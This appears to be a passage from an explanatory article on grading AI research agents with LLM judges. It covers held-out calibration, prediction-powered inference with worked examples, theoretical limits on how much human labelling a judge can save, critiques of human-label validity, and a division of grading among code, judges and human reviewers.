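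The evaluator should set aside some labelled runs while revising the judge's prompt and measure the final error rates only on those. All trials of the same task should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a prompt that fits only the details of one task will seem to work on new ones.

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The evaluator can check a new judge on the old labelled runs, without any new human labelling. When the agent changes, the evaluator can still use those runs to check that the judge behaves as before, but they include none of the new agent's mistakes, so people have to label some of the new agent's runs.

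### How much labelling a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, combines a few human labels with many verdicts:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs).

If the judge passes 64 of 100 reports and people pass 58 of the same 100, the judge's pass rate is 6 points higher than people's. If the judge also passes 65% of another 500 unlabelled reports, subtracting 6 points gives an estimated success rate of 59%. This works whatever the judge's error rates are, provided that the 100 reports are a random sample of the same agent's work. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

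The margins below are for agent A, with 100 labelled reports and 500 that only the judge has graded:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | ±9.6 points |
| Correction formula | ±9.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined version | ±6.8 points |

The correction formula does no better here than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate error rates and ignores how many of the 100 reports succeeded. However, it still works when the labelled set has a different mix of successes and failures from the set being graded, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

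Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how far any such method can go. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the agent succeeds (and at least half the time). A judge of that kind can at best double the value of the labels, so 100 labels do the work of 200 at most.

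This limit holds even when agreement is high. When most runs succeed, a judge that passes every run agrees with most of the labels but saves no labelling. In tests by Dorner and colleagues on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, judges cut the labelling needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply where judging is substantially easier than doing the task. That probably includes rubric grading of research reports for now, since the best agent on ResearchRubrics scored 68%, while several judges on RuVerBench were right more than 90% of the time. For agent A, whose judge agrees with people on 89% of reports, the factor could reach about 2.5. If the agent's success rate rose to 90% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the factor would fall to about 1.9, so a judge saves less labelling as the agent improves.

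A judge saves even less labelling when developers compare two versions of an agent, because both versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. In Li's main test, adding the judge's verdicts to human-style labels on 80 tasks narrowed the margin of error on the difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. A judge can still save developers a lot of time finding failed runs to investigate, a use these results don't measure.

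### Whether the labels measure the right thing

Both methods treat human labels as the truth. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this is often a mistake and that researchers adopted judges too early. In the social-science terms they borrow, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. The paper questions four common assumptions about judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

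On the first assumption, they argue that researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings, but that perhaps nobody has established what those ratings measure. Their main example is SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave judges scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or had them compare two summaries, and one study gave the judge no definition of fluency. A correlation between such different measurements is hard to interpret. They also cite evidence that judges confuse criteria, for example by letting relevance affect fluency scores.

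Lee and colleagues offer a partial reply, since a judge's verdicts can still yield an unbiased success rate if its error rates are known. But they assume that people's labels are correct, so their method corrects for the judge's errors and not for errors in the labels.

Narrower criteria are a better answer. People mostly agreed on RuVerBench's yes-or-no criteria, and there is little doubt about what "names the three right companies" measures. For programming tasks and database changes, code can check the result without human labels. Tests that use these checks avoid the objection to human ratings, but very high error rates have been found with them too, including those in Li's study.

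The same objection applies to human graders. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge this and trace much of the problem to decades of inconsistent human evaluation. They call for stricter standards and don't propose giving up judges. Their criticism is strongest for broad criteria such as completeness or overall quality, where scores can agree closely even though the question is poorly defined. One way to test such a score is to see whether it predicts something users care about, such as how many corrections a report needs before a client can read it.

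### Dividing the work between code, judges and people

Anthropic recommends code where possible, judges where necessary and people for checking. For the drug-company report, the division might look like this:

| Grader | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Code | The links open, and the agent stayed within its limit on searches. |
| Judge | The report names the right companies in any wording, and each cited page supports its budget. |
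| People | Cases the judge can't settle, failures of mandatory criteria, and a random sample of everything else |

An evaluator can send a case to a person when the judge answers "Unknown", when repeated votes split or when panel members disagree. The evaluator then has to include the human verdict in the total. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can bias the results if it abstains more often on work of a certain quality, and hard cases are likely to include more failures.

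Suppose the judge is unsure about 100 of 500 reports, and people grade all 100 and pass 40. The judge passes 320 of the other 400, so leaving out the uncertain reports would give a success rate of 80%. Because confident verdicts can also be wrong, people grade a random 50 of the 400. They pass 37 of the 50, while the judge passes 40, which lowers the estimate for all 400 by 6 points to 74%, or 296 reports. The overall success rate is then (40 + 296) / 500, or about 67%.

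Anthropic's guide says that occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust. Li's results suggest an exception when a judge's score will decide whether to release a new version of an agent. People should then label both versions' reports on the same fresh sample of tasks, without knowing which version wrote each report.
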